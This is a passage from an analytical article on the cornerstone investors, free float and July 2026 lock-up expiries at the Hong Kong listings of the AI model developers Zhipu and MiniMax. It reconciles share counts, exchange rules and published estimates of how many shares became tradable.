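# Cornerstone investors, free float and the July 2026 lock-up expiries at Zhipu and MiniMax

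## The two companies and their Hong Kong listings

Zhipu and MiniMax are Chinese developers of large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots and coding assistants. Zhipu listed on the Hong Kong Stock Exchange on 8 January 2026, and MiniMax followed the next day. AFP's *Chinese AI unicorn MiniMax soars 109 percent in Hong Kong debut* (2026) noted that their American rivals OpenAI and Anthropic had not yet announced public offerings. Investors had agreed beforehand to buy most of the shares on offer and hold them for six months, and nearly all the shares held by founders and earlier backers were under similar restrictions. As a result, about one Zhipu share in 25 and one MiniMax share in 20 could be traded during those six months, when both share prices multiplied.

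The prospectuses gave the dates on which the bans would end. The two cases therefore bear on the general question of what happens to a share price when a very small supply of tradable shares grows on a date known in advance. One simple answer is that the price changes little, because traders who know that more shares are coming should allow for them beforehand. Whether they can do so depends partly on how easily sceptics can bet against the price, which may be hard when so few shares are available to borrow.

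### The businesses

Zhipu, whose legal name is Knowledge Atlas Technology Joint Stock Company Limited, uses the name Z.ai abroad and trades under the stock code 2513. Researchers from Tsinghua University in Beijing founded it in June 2019. *Zhipu AI Soars in Hong Kong Stock Market Debut* (Lv, 2026) traces the company's origins to the Knowledge Engineering Laboratory of the university's computer science department, where Tang Jie, Zhipu's chief scientist, is a professor. *AI large-model company Zhipu gains more than 13% in HK debut* (Wang, 2026) lists Alibaba, Tencent and several local government funds among Zhipu's backers before the listing.

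Zhipu earns most of its revenue by installing its GLM models on customers' own machines. This on-premises work brought in 74% of its 2025 revenue of RMB724.3 million (about US$103 million), according to Knowledge Atlas Technology's *Annual Results Announcement for the Year Ended 31 December 2025*. The rest came from cloud services, mainly from developers and businesses paying to use the models over the internet. Nearly all the revenue came from customers in mainland China, including state-owned enterprises. The Exchange Asia's *China’s AI Firm Zhipu Rises On Debut But Trails Hardware Peers* credits Zhipu's backers with helping it win contracts with state-owned enterprises. Revenue grew by 132% in 2025, but the loss also grew, to RMB4.72 billion. Research and development cost RMB3.18 billion, more than four times revenue.

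MiniMax (legally MiniMax Group Inc., stock code 0100) is headquartered in Shanghai. Its founder and chief executive is Yan Junjie, a former vice president of the Chinese AI company SenseTime. *China's MiniMax to Become Fastest AI Firm to Go Public* (Liu, 2025) dates the founding to December 2021; other accounts give 2022. Unlike Zhipu, MiniMax sells mainly to consumers. Its products include the video generator Hailuo AI, a general assistant called MiniMax Agent, and Talkie and Xingye, two apps for chatting with AI characters. According to MiniMax's *Annual Report 2025* (2026), consumer products brought in 67% of revenue in 2025, and the rest came from businesses and developers. Customers outside mainland China accounted for 73% of revenue. Total revenue was US$79.0 million, up 159%.

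MiniMax reported a loss of US$1.87 billion for the year, of which US$1.59 billion came from an accounting charge on its preferred shares. Venture investors held these shares before the listing and could ask the company to redeem them. Accounting rules treat such shares as debt and require the company to restate them at current value. When the company's estimated value rises, so does the debt, and the company books the increase as a loss although it has paid out no money. The charge ended with the listing, when the preferred shares turned into ordinary ones. Excluding this charge, share-based pay and listing costs, MiniMax had an adjusted loss of US$251 million, slightly more than the US$244 million of 2024. Zhipu had a similar but smaller charge of RMB937 million, and its adjusted loss was RMB3.18 billion, or about US$450 million. Zhipu therefore lost far more on its actual business, although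 MiniMax's reported loss was much larger.

### How the offers worked

An initial public offering (IPO) is a company's first sale of shares to the public. The company and its underwriters, the banks that run the sale, set a single offer price for all the shares sold. Once trading begins, buyers and sellers determine the price. Zhipu set its offer price at HK$116.20. MiniMax announced a range of HK$151 to HK$165 and sold its shares at the top of that range.

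Issued shares are all the shares of a company that exist, whether or not their holders may sell them. Market value is the latest share price multiplied by that number:

market value = share price × issued shares

A company's market value, its share price multiplied by the number of shares in issue, is easy to misread when few shares trade. MiniMax had 280.1 million shares in issue before the offer and 309.3 million on its first day of trading. Those 309.3 million shares were worth HK$51.0 billion at the offer price of HK$165 and HK$106.7 billion at the first-day closing price of HK$345. The trades that produced this one-day gain of nearly HK$56 billion involved only the small part of the company that holders were free to sell. The other holders were not allowed to sell, so the first day's trading did not show whether they could have found buyers at HK$345.

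Three groups of shareholders may be subject to a lock-up, a contractual or legal ban on selling for a set time after listing. Cornerstone investors are named in the prospectus and guaranteed a set amount of IPO shares at the offer price. In return, they agree not to sell those shares for a period, usually six months. Pre-IPO investors, such as venture capital funds, bought before the listing. The third group is founders and key staff who hold shares. The lock-up expiry is the end of the ban, and the dates used here (8 July 2026 for Zhipu, 9 July for MiniMax) are the first days on which holders could sell. The free float is the shares that can trade, given here as a percentage of all issued shares.

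An investor who thinks a share is overpriced can sell it short, which means borrowing shares, selling them, and hoping to buy them back for less before returning them. The short seller needs a holder who is willing and able to lend, and pays that holder a fee.

The over-allotment option lets underwriters have the company issue up to 15% more shares at the offer price after an IPO. The underwriters first sell more shares than the company has offered, which leaves them short. If the price then falls below the offer price, they can buy the missing shares in the market, which supports the price. If the price rises, buying in the market would cost them money, so they use the option instead. Both companies' share prices rose. MiniMax's option was exercised in full on 9 January, and Knowledge Atlas Technology's *Full Exercise of the Over-allotment Option* (2026) records that Zhipu's was exercised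 in full on 4 February.

MiniMax also had an "offer size adjustment option", which, according to its formal notice of the offer, let the underwriters enlarge the sale by 15% shortly before trading began if demand was strong. They did so, and the over-allotment option then applied to the enlarged number of shares. Together, the two options raised the offer by 32%, from 25.4 million shares to 33.6 million.

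| | Zhipu | MiniMax |
|---|---|---|
| First day of trading | 8 January 2026 | 9 January 2026 |
| Offer price | HK$116.20 | HK$165.00 |
| Shares offered before any increase | 37,419,500 | 25,389,220 |
| Shares added just before listing | none | 3,808,380 |
| Shares added by over-allotment | 5,612,900 | 4,379,640 |
| Money raised before over-allotment | HK$4.35 billion | HK$4.82 billion |
| Money raised in all | HK$5.00 billion | HK$5.54 billion |
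| Market value at the offer price, before over-allotment | about HK$51 billion | about HK$51 billion |
| First-day closing price | HK$131.50 (up 13.2%) | HK$345.00 (up 109.1%) |
| Market value at that close | HK$57.9 billion | HK$106.7 billion |

Published valuations vary slightly depending on which shares they include. Baker McKenzie, the law firm that advised Zhipu's underwriters, put the company at about HK$51 billion without the over-allotment shares. Caixin's *Zhipu AI Seeks Up to $640 Million in Hong Kong IPO* (2025) gives HK$51.8 billion, which fits a count that includes them. Lv gives Zhipu's first-day closing price as HK$130.60, while Wang and The Exchange Asia give HK$131.50.

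### The first two days

Zhipu and MiniMax had almost exactly the same market value at their offer prices, but their values were far apart after each had traded for one day. Zhipu opened below its offer price and recovered to a modest gain, then rose another 20.6% on its second day. MiniMax opened at HK$235.40 and kept climbing, according to RTHK's *MiniMax share price doubles on Hong Kong debut* (2026).

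The Exchange Asia attributed Zhipu's quiet start to a preference for hardware. Chipmakers had done much better on their debuts, and Gary Tan, a portfolio manager at Allspring Global Investments, thought investors still leaned towards "tangible infrastructure". This may be part of the explanation, but MiniMax also makes software, and its shares doubled the next day. MiniMax differed from Zhipu in its consumer products and foreign revenue. It also drew more demand from the institutions that take up most of a Hong Kong offer. They ordered 37 times the shares available to them, according to TechNode, compared with 15.3 times for Zhipu.

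Orders from the Hong Kong public were even larger relative to the shares available, at about 1,159 times for Zhipu and 1,837 times for MiniMax. MiniMax had initially set aside only 5% of its offer for the public, worth about HK$209 million, and applicants ordered about HK$385 billion. These figures probably overstate demand, because people who expect to receive a small fraction of their order tend to request far more than they want. Even allowing for heavy over-ordering, many applicants must have received few shares or none, and had to buy in the market if they wanted more.

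The shares were hard to value because neither company was profitable and revenue was small relative to the prices. At the offer price, Zhipu was valued at about 64 times its 2025 revenue and MiniMax at about 83 times. By the end of its first day of trading, MiniMax had passed 170 times. Douglas Kim, an analyst who publishes on the research platform Smartkarma, valued Zhipu at HK$223 a share, nearly twice the offer price, by assuming it was worth 100 times sales. Another analyst could have chosen 50 or 150 without being obviously wrong. When opinions vary that widely and few shares are available, the most optimistic buyers can set the price.

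### Mainland and offshore shares

The companies are also incorporated in different places, which affected who could sell shares in July. Zhipu is a mainland Chinese company, and its shares listed in Hong Kong are known as H shares. It also has unlisted shares, which holders cannot sell on the exchange unless the company first converts them into H shares. Knowledge Atlas Technology's *Monthly Return for Equity Issuer and Hong Kong Depositary Receipts* (2026) lists 215.7 million H shares in January, about half of the roughly 440 million shares in issue. The usual market value figure applies the H-share price to the unlisted shares as well.

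MiniMax is incorporated in the Cayman Islands, as is common among Chinese technology firms with foreign investors, and has no such block of unlisted mainland shares. Its Class A shares trade in Hong Kong, while its Class B shares, about a quarter of the total, carry ten votes each and belong to Yan and the company's president, Yun Yeyi. Venture funds and corporate backers hold Class A shares, so they could sell directly on the exchange once their lock-ups ended.

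### From the listings to December

Cornerstone investors took well over half of each offer. Eleven of them bought more than HK$2.98 billion of Zhipu's HK$4.35 billion offer, according to Linklaters (2026), the law firm that advised the company, and fourteen committed about US$349 million to MiniMax, according to Pandaily's *MiniMax Launches IPO, Set to List on HKEX on January 9* (2025). With those shares out of the market, prices rose sharply, and by about June Zhipu traded at more than ten times its offer price, as Wu and Singh reported in *China's Zhipu AI plans to apply for Shanghai's Sci-Tech Board listing*. The lock-ups ended on 8 and 9 July, and within days Zhipu sold new shares for about HK$31.4 billion, more than six times what its IPO had raised. Both share prices fell far below their peaks in the following months.

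## Cornerstone investors: what they promised and what they received

Cornerstone investors commit before an offer opens, when nobody knows how many others will buy. In exchange for a lock-up, they get a guaranteed allocation, which is worth little if few others want the shares. In MiniMax's offer it was worth a great deal, because most ordinary institutions received a small fraction of what they ordered.

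### From agreement to allotment

MiniMax signed agreements with its fourteen cornerstone investors before it published its prospectus, which named them, on 31 December 2025. Everyone else could start placing orders that day. According to MiniMax's notice of the offer, applications from the Hong Kong public closed at noon on 6 January, the price had to be fixed by noon on 7 January, and the company had until 11 p.m. on 8 January to announce how it had allocated the shares. Trading began the next morning.

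The cornerstones therefore signed knowing only that the price would fall between HK$151 and HK$165. Each had committed a fixed sum, so a higher price meant fewer shares. The Abu Dhabi Investment Authority (ADIA), a sovereign wealth fund, put in US$65 million. MEXC's *Adia backs IPO of Chinese AI startup MiniMax* (2025) gives its purchase as 3.35 million shares, which is consistent with a price at the bottom of the range. At the final price of HK$165, the same money bought about 3.06 million. Zhipu's cornerstones did not face this uncertainty, because Zhipu announced a single price of HK$116.20 when its offer opened.

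Under Chapter 4.15 of the Hong Kong exchange's *Guide for New Listing Applicants*, a company may give a cornerstone a guaranteed allocation at the final offer price but no other direct or indirect benefit. This rules out a discount, for example, or a private promise from the founder to buy the shares back if the price falls. Companies therefore declare in their prospectuses that they have no side arrangements with their cornerstones. Other buyers may take a cornerstone's presence as a sign that a careful investor thinks the price is fair, and they would be misled if the cornerstone had secretly been promised its money back.

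Ordinary institutions buy through bookbuilding, in which they tell the underwriters how many shares they want and at what price, and the underwriters decide how many each will get. The underwriters may cut an order heavily or refuse it, but an institution that receives shares can sell them on the first morning of trading. According to a report in The Edge Singapore, MiniMax's offer drew more than 460 institutional bids, for over 70 times the shares left after the cornerstones' allocation. Baillie Gifford, a Scottish investment firm, and GIC, one of Singapore's sovereign wealth funds, were among the buyers. TechNode gave a lower figure of 37 times for the institutional part of the offer, probably because it includes the cornerstones' shares, each of which was ordered only once.

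Comparing ADIA with a fund that ordered the same US$65 million of MiniMax shares through the ordinary process shows how much the guarantee was worth. If the underwriters had cut every order by a factor of 70, the fund would have received about US$0.93 million of shares and made a profit of about US$1 million by selling them all at the first day's closing price of HK$345. ADIA, with its full US$65 million, would match that profit at a July price of about HK$168, only 1.6% above the offer price. In practice, underwriters tend to favour large funds that they expect to hold the shares. But even a fund that received ten times its proportional share would have made about US$10 million, which ADIA would match at a July price of about HK$191.

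When an offer is unpopular, cornerstones are worse off than ordinary bidders. Ordinary bidders get all the shares they ask for, can withdraw before the price is fixed if they hear that demand is weak, and can sell at once if the price starts to fall. Cornerstones have to buy regardless and cannot sell for six months.

### Who the cornerstones were

MiniMax's fourteen cornerstones committed a total of about US$350 million (about HK$2.72 billion), according to The Star's *Alibaba, Abu Dhabi back AI startup MiniMax’s IPO* (2026). The average commitment was US$25 million. ADIA committed more than two and a half times that, or nearly a fifth of the total.

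Most of the other well-known names were investment managers. *Chinese AI Developer MiniMax Launches Hong Kong IPO, Targets Jan. 9 Debut* (Liao, 2025) lists Aspex Management, a Hong Kong hedge fund firm; Eastspring Investments, the Asian fund manager of the insurer Prudential; South Korea's Mirae Asset; and E Fund Management, one of mainland China's largest mutual fund companies. Perseverance Asset Management, a Chinese private fund manager, and the venture capital investor IDG also took part. Alibaba was the only large technology company among the well-known names.

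Zhipu had fewer cornerstones, but they committed more. Its eleven invested about HK$2.98 billion, an average of HK$271 million (US$35 million) each. They were also more closely tied to mainland China. The largest was JSC International Investment Fund, which invested on behalf of Beijing state funds. JSC is a segregated portfolio company, which can keep different clients' money in separate compartments, so its name alone does not show whose money it is investing.

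Pandaily's *Zhipu AI Launches Hong Kong IPO With HK$3 Billion in Cornerstone Commitments* (2025) also names Taikang Life, an insurer, and GF Fund Management, a mutual fund company. A fourth name on its list, "Hillhouse High Yield", is probably a mistranslation of Gaoyi, the Chinese name of Perseverance. If so, Perseverance was a cornerstone investor in both offers, and its lock-ups expired on two consecutive days in July.

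### Alibaba's double role

Alibaba was already MiniMax's largest outside shareholder before the offer. Its subsidiary Alisoft China held 38.2 million shares, or 13.66% of the company, according to MiniMax's draft prospectus. Alibaba also did business with MiniMax. In MiniMax's view, this did not compromise Alibaba's independence as an investor, because the business relationship had begun before Alibaba first invested and Alibaba had no part in daily operations.

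Exchange rules make it hard for a shareholder in this position to buy more shares in the IPO. Under Rule 10.04, existing shareholders can take part only if the company gives them no preferential treatment, and a guaranteed allocation is preferential. The exchange's placing guidelines also require its consent before underwriters allocate shares to an existing shareholder. Rule 9.09(b) bars "core connected persons", including anyone with 10% or more of the votes at a general meeting, from dealing in the shares shortly before a listing.

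An existing shareholder who wants to become a cornerstone therefore needs the exchange to waive the rules that prevent this and to consent to the allocation. The exchange did both for an existing shareholder in another company's offer in October 2024. The waiver lets the shareholder receive the same guaranteed allocation as other cornerstones, at the same price. It does not make the shareholder a member of the public, and MiniMax could not count Alisoft's shares towards the exchange's minimum for publicly held shares.

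Unlike a new investor, Alibaba had an existing stake that the IPO would dilute, which gave it an extra reason to buy. The 33.6 million new shares reduced Alisoft's holding from 13.7% of the company to 12.2%. To stay at 13.7%, Alibaba would have had to buy about 4.6 million shares, more than a quarter of all the shares the cornerstone investors bought.

Alibaba's existing holding also makes it harder for other investors to draw conclusions from its decision to buy. Alibaba knew the company well and was willing to pay HK$165 (about US$21.20) a share, 40% more than venture investors had paid in MiniMax's last private funding round in August 2025. But its old shares were worth HK$6.3 billion at the offer price, and each HK$10 rise in the share price added HK$382 million. A shareholder with that much at stake might buy a few more shares to help the listing succeed even if it thought them slightly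 expensive. The same applies more weakly to IDG, since two funds managed by IDG Capital held 2.8% of MiniMax before the offer.

### How much of each offer they took

Dividing each group's commitment by the offer price gives the number of shares it received:

MiniMax: HK$2.72 billion ÷ HK$165 ≈ 16.5 million shares

Zhipu: HK$2.98 billion ÷ HK$116.20 ≈ 25.6 million shares

The cornerstone investors' shares were equal to 65% and 69% of the shares the two companies originally offered. The proportions fell when the underwriters used their options to enlarge the offers, because the extra shares went to other buyers.

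| | Zhipu | MiniMax |
|---|---|---|
| Number of cornerstones | 11 | 14 |
| Total commitment | HK$2.98 billion | HK$2.72 billion |
| Shares received | 25.6 million | 16.5 million |
| Share of the original offer | 69% | 65% |
| Share of the final offer, with all options | 60% | 49% |
| Share of the whole company after the IPO | 5.8% | 5.3% |

The cornerstone investors took all but 8.9 million of the 25.4 million shares MiniMax originally offered. The company initially reserved 1.3 million of the remaining shares for the Hong Kong public, leaving about 7.6 million for the hundreds of other institutions that wanted them.

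The cornerstones owned only a small part of each company (last row of the table), far less than the founders and earlier investors. They mattered so much to trading because the offers were also small, and nearly all the shares outside the offers were under separate lock-ups.

### What the company gains

Cornerstones reduce the risk that an offer fails. At the bottom of MiniMax's price range, its cornerstones' money would have covered 71% of the original offer before any other investor ordered shares. This was useful protection for a company with large losses selling shares over the New Year holiday. Weak demand could also have lowered the price. If institutions had ordered too few shares and the underwriters had moved the surplus to the Hong Kong public, the terms of the offer would have required MiniMax to sell at HK$151 instead of HK$165. On the original 25.4 million shares, that would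 have cost the company about HK$355 million.

MiniMax had to decide on this protection in December, before it could see that institutions would order the remaining shares more than 70 times over. Some of those orders may have come in because the cornerstones had already signed, so the heavy demand does not show that the protection was unnecessary.

The second argument for cornerstones is that they may attract other buyers. A small investor cannot easily judge a company valued at 83 times its revenue. ADIA has the resources to study it closely, and by accepting a six-month lock-up it shows that it is not just hoping for a first-day profit. How much others should infer depends on the cornerstone's motives. Alibaba had an existing stake to protect. State funds may want to support a local company as well as earn a return. If so, Beijing money in Zhipu's offer was better evidence of political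 backing than of a fair price.

The two offers give this argument only modest support. Cornerstones took a similar proportion of both, yet MiniMax drew far more demand from other institutions and had a much better first day of trading, so the size of the cornerstones' share clearly does not determine demand by itself. Who the cornerstones are may matter more, and MiniMax's were more international. But MiniMax also had more foreign revenue and a consumer business, either of which could have attracted both the foreign cornerstones and the other buyers.

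The same difficulty affects any simple comparison of IPOs with and without cornerstones. Investors such as ADIA can choose among many offers and presumably pick companies they expect to do well. If those companies' shares then perform better, the cornerstones may have helped, or they may just have chosen well. A convincing test would have to compare companies that were equally attractive beforehand, which is hard to establish from a prospectus.

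### What it costs

The first drawback is that a few investors get privileged access to shares that many others want. MiniMax sold 33.6 million shares at HK$165, and they closed the first day at HK$345. The total difference was HK$6.0 billion, more than the HK$5.5 billion the company raised. About half of this paper gain, HK$3.0 billion, went to the cornerstones. Zhipu's cornerstones had a first-day paper gain of only HK$0.4 billion.

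These gains came largely at the expense of the existing shareholders, who gave up part of the company for less than the market was soon willing to pay. The cornerstones were not to blame for the full amount. MiniMax had set its maximum price before it knew how strong demand would be, and ordinary institutions and the public also paid HK$165. The price might not have reached HK$345 if all 33.6 million shares had been free to trade. Still, MiniMax had orders for 70 times the available shares and could probably have charged more, and the guaranteed allocations gave much of the benefit of the low price to fourteen investors chosen in advance.

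Cornerstone investors also take shares out of the market. For six months they could not sell to investors who had missed out in the offer, however high the price went. An ordinary long-term fund might also have held its shares that long, but it could have sold when the price doubled.

All the cornerstones' shares in a company become tradable on the same day. For Zhipu, the number of tradable shares from the IPO would rise from 17.4 million to 43.0 million, and for MiniMax from 17.1 million to 33.6 million. Each cornerstone that wants to sell therefore has a reason to do so before the others push the price down.

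According to Howse Williams' *Capital Markets Quarterly* (2024), a newsletter from a Hong Kong law firm, the exchange had asked for views on whether to keep the single six-month lock-up or allow a "staggered release", in which half of a cornerstone's shares would come free before the rest. Zhipu's and MiniMax's cornerstones were still under the single lock-up. A staggered release would have freed about 12.8 million Zhipu shares and 8.2 million MiniMax shares earlier in the year, making the July expiries smaller and allowing cornerstones to sell while both share prices were still climbing.

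## Which shares could trade, and when

In May 2026, HSBC put the free float at 5% of MiniMax and 4% of Zhipu, as Yu and Vishnoi reported in *China’s hot, unprofitable AI stocks are hard to short until July* (2026). Another 65% of MiniMax would stay locked until 8 July, and the executives' shares until January 2027. At Zhipu, the cornerstone investors' 6% would stay locked until 7 July. Another 40%, held by employees and others, would begin to unlock in January 2027.

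HSBC's figures for Zhipu add up to only half of the company. Its 65% figure for MiniMax is about twelve times the stake that cornerstone investors bought, and Chinese news reports gave much smaller figures than HSBC for the July release. The companies' own share counts explain most of these differences.

### Counting the free float

Before July, all the tradable shares came from the IPOs, because every older share was under some restriction. Each company's free float is therefore the shares it sold in its IPO, minus the cornerstone investors' shares, divided by its total issued shares.

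Zhipu originally offered 37,419,500 shares. Its cornerstones took 25,681,600 of them, according to Caixin's *智谱基石解禁首日涨13% 近七成解禁股份对应投资者表态长期持有* (2026):

37,419,500 − 25,681,600 = 11,737,900 shares

That was 2.7% of the roughly 440 million shares in issue on the first day. The over-allotment option added 5,612,900 shares, none of which went to the cornerstones:

11,737,900 + 5,612,900 = 17,350,800 shares

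Zhipu then had about 446 million shares in issue, so its free float was 3.9%, which rounds to HSBC's 4%. The size of the over-allotment also fits the terms of the offer. Fifteen per cent of the original offer is 5,612,925 shares, and Zhipu's shares trade in lots of 100, according to the exchange operator HKEX's listing notice, *KNOWLEDGE ATLAS&lt;02513&gt;* (2026).

Caixin's *智谱IPO禁售期满反升13% 如何看待港股解禁潮？* (2026) seems to mix figures from before and after the over-allotment. Its free float of 2.67% excludes the over-allotment shares, but its figure for the cornerstones' stake, 5.76% of the company, is correct only if the total includes them.

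Leaving out the over-allotment shares makes the July expiry look larger than it was. Caixin calculated that the number of tradable shares would rise to 3.2 times its earlier level, and Lee (2026), in *From scarcity to execution*, similarly expected the free float to triple. With the over-allotment shares included, the free float rose to only about 2.5 times its earlier level.

The lower figure may have been wrong even on the first day of trading. Zhipu's underwriters used the whole over-allotment option, so they had presumably sold all 5.6 million extra shares at the start. The buyers could then have traded them from 8 January, because the underwriters could borrow shares to deliver or ask other investors to wait for theirs.

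MiniMax's original offer and its two increases add up as follows:

25,389,220 + 3,808,380 + 4,379,640 = 33,577,240 shares

MiniMax's *The Stock Exchange’s Approval of the Company as a Commercial Company* (2026), an announcement of 13 March, lists 313,635,308 issued shares. That equals the number of shares before the offer plus the 33,577,240 new ones, which confirms that the company issued both increases in full. Cornerstone investors bought about 16.5 million of the new shares, leaving 17.1 million, or 5.4% of the company, for everyone else.

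When Zhipu and MiniMax enlarged their offers, none of the extra shares went to cornerstone investors, so the free float grew by a much larger percentage than the offers did. MiniMax's offer grew by 32%, but its freely tradable shares almost doubled, from 8.9 million to 17.1 million. Zhipu's offer grew by 15% and its freely tradable shares by 48%.

### Lock-ups for specialist technology companies

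Hong Kong normally requires a company to have profits or substantial revenue before it lists. Chapter 18C of the listing rules relaxes this for "specialist technology companies", including AI developers, but imposes lock-ups on some of their shareholders. The length of the lock-ups depends on whether the company is a Commercial Company, with revenue of at least HK$250 million in its latest audited year, or a Pre-Commercial Company, with less.

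Rule 18C.14 restricts share sales by two groups. Founders, executive directors, senior managers and leading technical staff ("key persons") cannot sell for 12 months after a Commercial Company lists, or 24 months after a Pre-Commercial Company lists. Experienced outside investors who bought substantial stakes at least a year before the company applied to list ("Pathfinder" investors) cannot sell for six months at a Commercial Company, or 12 months at a Pre-Commercial one. Any restriction on other venture investors has to come from a contract or another law.

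MiniMax listed as a Pre-Commercial Company because the exchange assessed it on its 2024 revenue of US$30.5 million (about HK$237 million), which was just below the threshold for a Commercial Company. Its Pathfinder investors therefore could not sell until January 2027, and its key persons until January 2028.

MiniMax's 2025 revenue of US$79.0 million was well above the threshold. The company applied for the change of status, and the exchange approved it. Under the new dates in the March announcement, the key persons' lock-ups would end in January 2027 and those of the Pathfinder investors (the video game company miHoYo and two IDG funds) in July 2026.

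The change added 25.8 million shares, about one and a half times MiniMax's whole free float, to those whose Chapter 18C lock-ups would end in July. Careful investors could have anticipated this before the listing, because MiniMax had told them that earning more than HK$250 million in 2025 could shorten the lock-ups. It had already earned about US$53 million, or more than HK$400 million, in the first nine months of that year.

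Zhipu almost certainly listed under Chapter 18C as a Commercial Company, with lock-ups of 12 months for key persons and six months for Pathfinder investors. Its 2024 revenue of about RMB312 million (roughly HK$340 million) was enough for a Commercial Company but below the HK$500 million that a loss-making company needs under the ordinary listing rules. The exchange adds a "P" to the short names of Pre-Commercial Companies, as it did for MiniMax until March, and Zhipu's short name in HKEX's notice has no "P".

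### Zhipu's schedule

| Holder | Shares | Share of company | First day of possible sale | Source of restriction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IPO buyers other than cornerstones | 17.4 million | 3.9% | 8 January 2026 | None |
| Cornerstone investors | 25.7 million | 5.8% | 8 July 2026 | Cornerstone agreements |
| Earlier shareholders with H shares | about 178 million | 40% | From January 2027 | Probably mainland company law, and Chapter 18C for key persons |
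| Holders of unlisted shares | about 225 million | 50% | No date; the company must first convert them into H shares | Unlisted status, as well as company law |

HSBC's figures for Zhipu reach only 50% because they exclude the unlisted shares. Of the 215.7 million H shares in January, 37.4 million came from the original offer, so the other 178.3 million must be older shares the company had converted into H shares. They make up 40% of the company, the same percentage HSBC attributed to "employees and others".

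The unlisted shares also explain why sources give different percentages for the same July release of 25.68 million cornerstone shares. Lee puts it at 11.9% of Zhipu's H shares, while The Standard (2026), a Hong Kong newspaper, puts it at 5.8% of the whole company.

Under Chapter 18C alone, Pathfinder investors in both Zhipu and MiniMax could have sold after six months. Other early investors could have sold even sooner, unless they had signed lock-up agreements. The chapter therefore doesn't explain why only the cornerstones' shares were released from lock-up in July.

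Mainland China's Company Law provides a likely explanation. Under Article 160, shareholders cannot transfer shares that a company issued before its public offering until one year after its shares begin trading on an exchange. The law applies to Zhipu, a mainland company, but not to MiniMax, a Cayman Islands company. At Zhipu, the restriction covers all pre-IPO shares, including those held by founders, staff and venture funds, but not the shares Zhipu issued to cornerstone investors in the IPO.

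The law is a more likely reason for the January 2027 date in Zhipu's schedule than a set of one-year contracts. It applied automatically to every earlier shareholder, while contracts would have had the same effect only if they bound all of them. Press accounts of the schedule give the date without citing the law.

The ban depends on the share rather than the holder. For example, Luster LightTech, a Chinese machine-vision company, was both an early shareholder in Zhipu and a cornerstone, according to 董's article *“解禁必跌魔咒”失效？* on the financial news site Wallstreetcn. If the company-law explanation is right, Luster could sell its IPO shares on 8 July but had to keep any older shares for another six months.

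The January 2027 release will be much larger than the one in July. Its 178 million H shares are more than four times the 43.0 million that the IPO had made tradable by July. They may become tradable in stages from January rather than all on one day, as 李 (2026) expected in *千亿解禁压顶*, a report for the business news outlet Yicai.

### MiniMax's schedule

Because the one-year ban did not apply to MiniMax, many more of its early investors could sell in July.

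| Holder | Shares | Share of company | First day of possible sale | Source of restriction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IPO buyers other than cornerstones | 17.1 million | 5.4% | 9 January 2026 | None |
| Cornerstone investors | 16.5 million | 5.3% | 9 July 2026 | Cornerstone agreements |
| miHoYo | 17.9 million | 5.7% | 9 July 2026 under the rules | Rule 18C.14 and a voluntary undertaking |
| IDG funds (pre-IPO stake) | 7.8 million | 2.5% | 9 July 2026 under the rules | Rule 18C.14 and a voluntary undertaking |
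| Alibaba (pre-IPO stake) | 38.2 million | 12.2% | Probably 9 July 2026 | Contractual undertaking |
| Other pre-IPO investors | 109.1 million | 34.8% | Probably 9 July 2026 | Contractual undertakings |
| Staff share trust, excluding directors' options | 15.5 million | 4.9% | Disputed | Probably a contractual undertaking |
| Four executive directors | 91.5 million | 29.2% | January 2027 | Rule 18C.14 |

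The four directors are the founders, Yan and Yun, and their colleagues Zhao Pengyu and Zhou Yucong. Yan's vehicles hold 79.1 million shares, more than a quarter of the company.

The founders have a reason not to sell even after January. Most of their shares are Class B shares, which lose their extra votes when someone else buys them. Selling these would reduce the founders' voting power much more than selling the same number of shares without extra votes.

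### How large was MiniMax's July release?

HSBC's 65% matches what remains after taking away the free float and the directors' shares:

313.6 million − 17.1 million − 91.5 million ≈ 205 million shares, or 65%

Most of this block, 173 million shares, belonged to venture funds and companies that had invested before the IPO, often at much lower prices. MiniMax's first private investors had paid US$1.69 a share, compared with about US$21 in the IPO. Cornerstones and employees, to whom Yu and Vishnoi attribute the block, held only about 32 million shares, or 10% of the company.

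Other published figures for the release are much lower:

| Source | Shares coming free | Share of company | Tradable shares afterwards, compared with before |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Standard | 16.5 million | 5.3% | 2 times |
| 李 | 107 million | 34.25% | 7 times |
| Caixin | more than 150 million | more than 48% | about 10 times |
| HSBC | about 205 million | 65% | 13 times |

The Standard counted only the cornerstone investors' MiniMax shares and valued them at HK$5.7 billion. A few days earlier, 李 had valued the release at nearly HK$40 billion. Almost all of the difference comes from the number of shares counted, although the share price also moved between the two reports.

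李 does not name the holders of the 107 million shares, but the figure may be based on the preferred shares held by MiniMax's early investors. They held 171.4 million before the listing. Excluding those held by Alibaba, miHoYo and IDG leaves 107.4 million, or 34.24% of the company. If the figure was calculated this way, it omits the cornerstones, who were certainly free to sell on 9 July. miHoYo and IDG may have been excluded because they had also given voluntary lock-up undertakings, which MiniMax noted in its March announcement without repeating the terms.

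The figure of about 49% appears in 鲍, in *解禁日“不跌反涨”近13%后，智谱折价配售315亿港元*, another Wallstreetcn article, which describes the release as covering the cornerstones and some of the pre-IPO investors. Two different calculations give roughly this result:

- All the pre-IPO investors and cornerstones, without Alibaba's older stake, held about 151 million shares, or 48.2%.
- All the preferred shares except miHoYo's come to about 153 million, or 48.9%.

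The first fits 鲍's description better because it includes the cornerstones. It also has a plausible rationale, since the exchange does not treat Alibaba as a member of the public. The second is closer to 49%. With so many groups of shareholders to combine, a close match could be a coincidence.

Staff shares are too few to explain these gaps. MiniMax keeps shares for its employees' options in a trust vehicle called MiniMax Gene, which held 20.9 million Class A shares according to MiniMax's draft prospectus. About 5.4 million are for options belonging to Yun, Zhao and Zhou. The other 15.5 million are for other staff and make up only 4.9% of the company. Leaving those out would reduce HSBC's figure from 65% to 60%, still far above 49%.

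It is less clear whether those 15.5 million shares became tradable in July. 董 reported that the founding team had volunteered for a 12-month lock-up and that the July release included neither founders' nor employees' shares. The 12-month period is right for the founders, but it was mandatory under Rule 18C.14, which had required 24 months until March.

The filings better support HSBC's decision to count ordinary employees' shares in the July release. MiniMax's list of January 2027 lock-ups includes the three directors' options but not the rest of the trust's shares, so Chapter 18C did not restrict the latter. The trust probably had the same kind of contractual lock-up as the pre-IPO investors. Even if that lock-up ended in July, employees would have had to exercise their options before selling, so their shares would probably have reached the market more slowly than a venture fund's.

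The release was therefore most likely about 190 million shares, or 60% of the company, plus whatever employees could sell. If miHoYo, IDG or other early investors promised to hold their shares for longer, the release was smaller. Even a 34% release would have increased MiniMax's tradable shares about sevenfold, compared with two and a half times at Zhipu.

### Why the dates differ by a day

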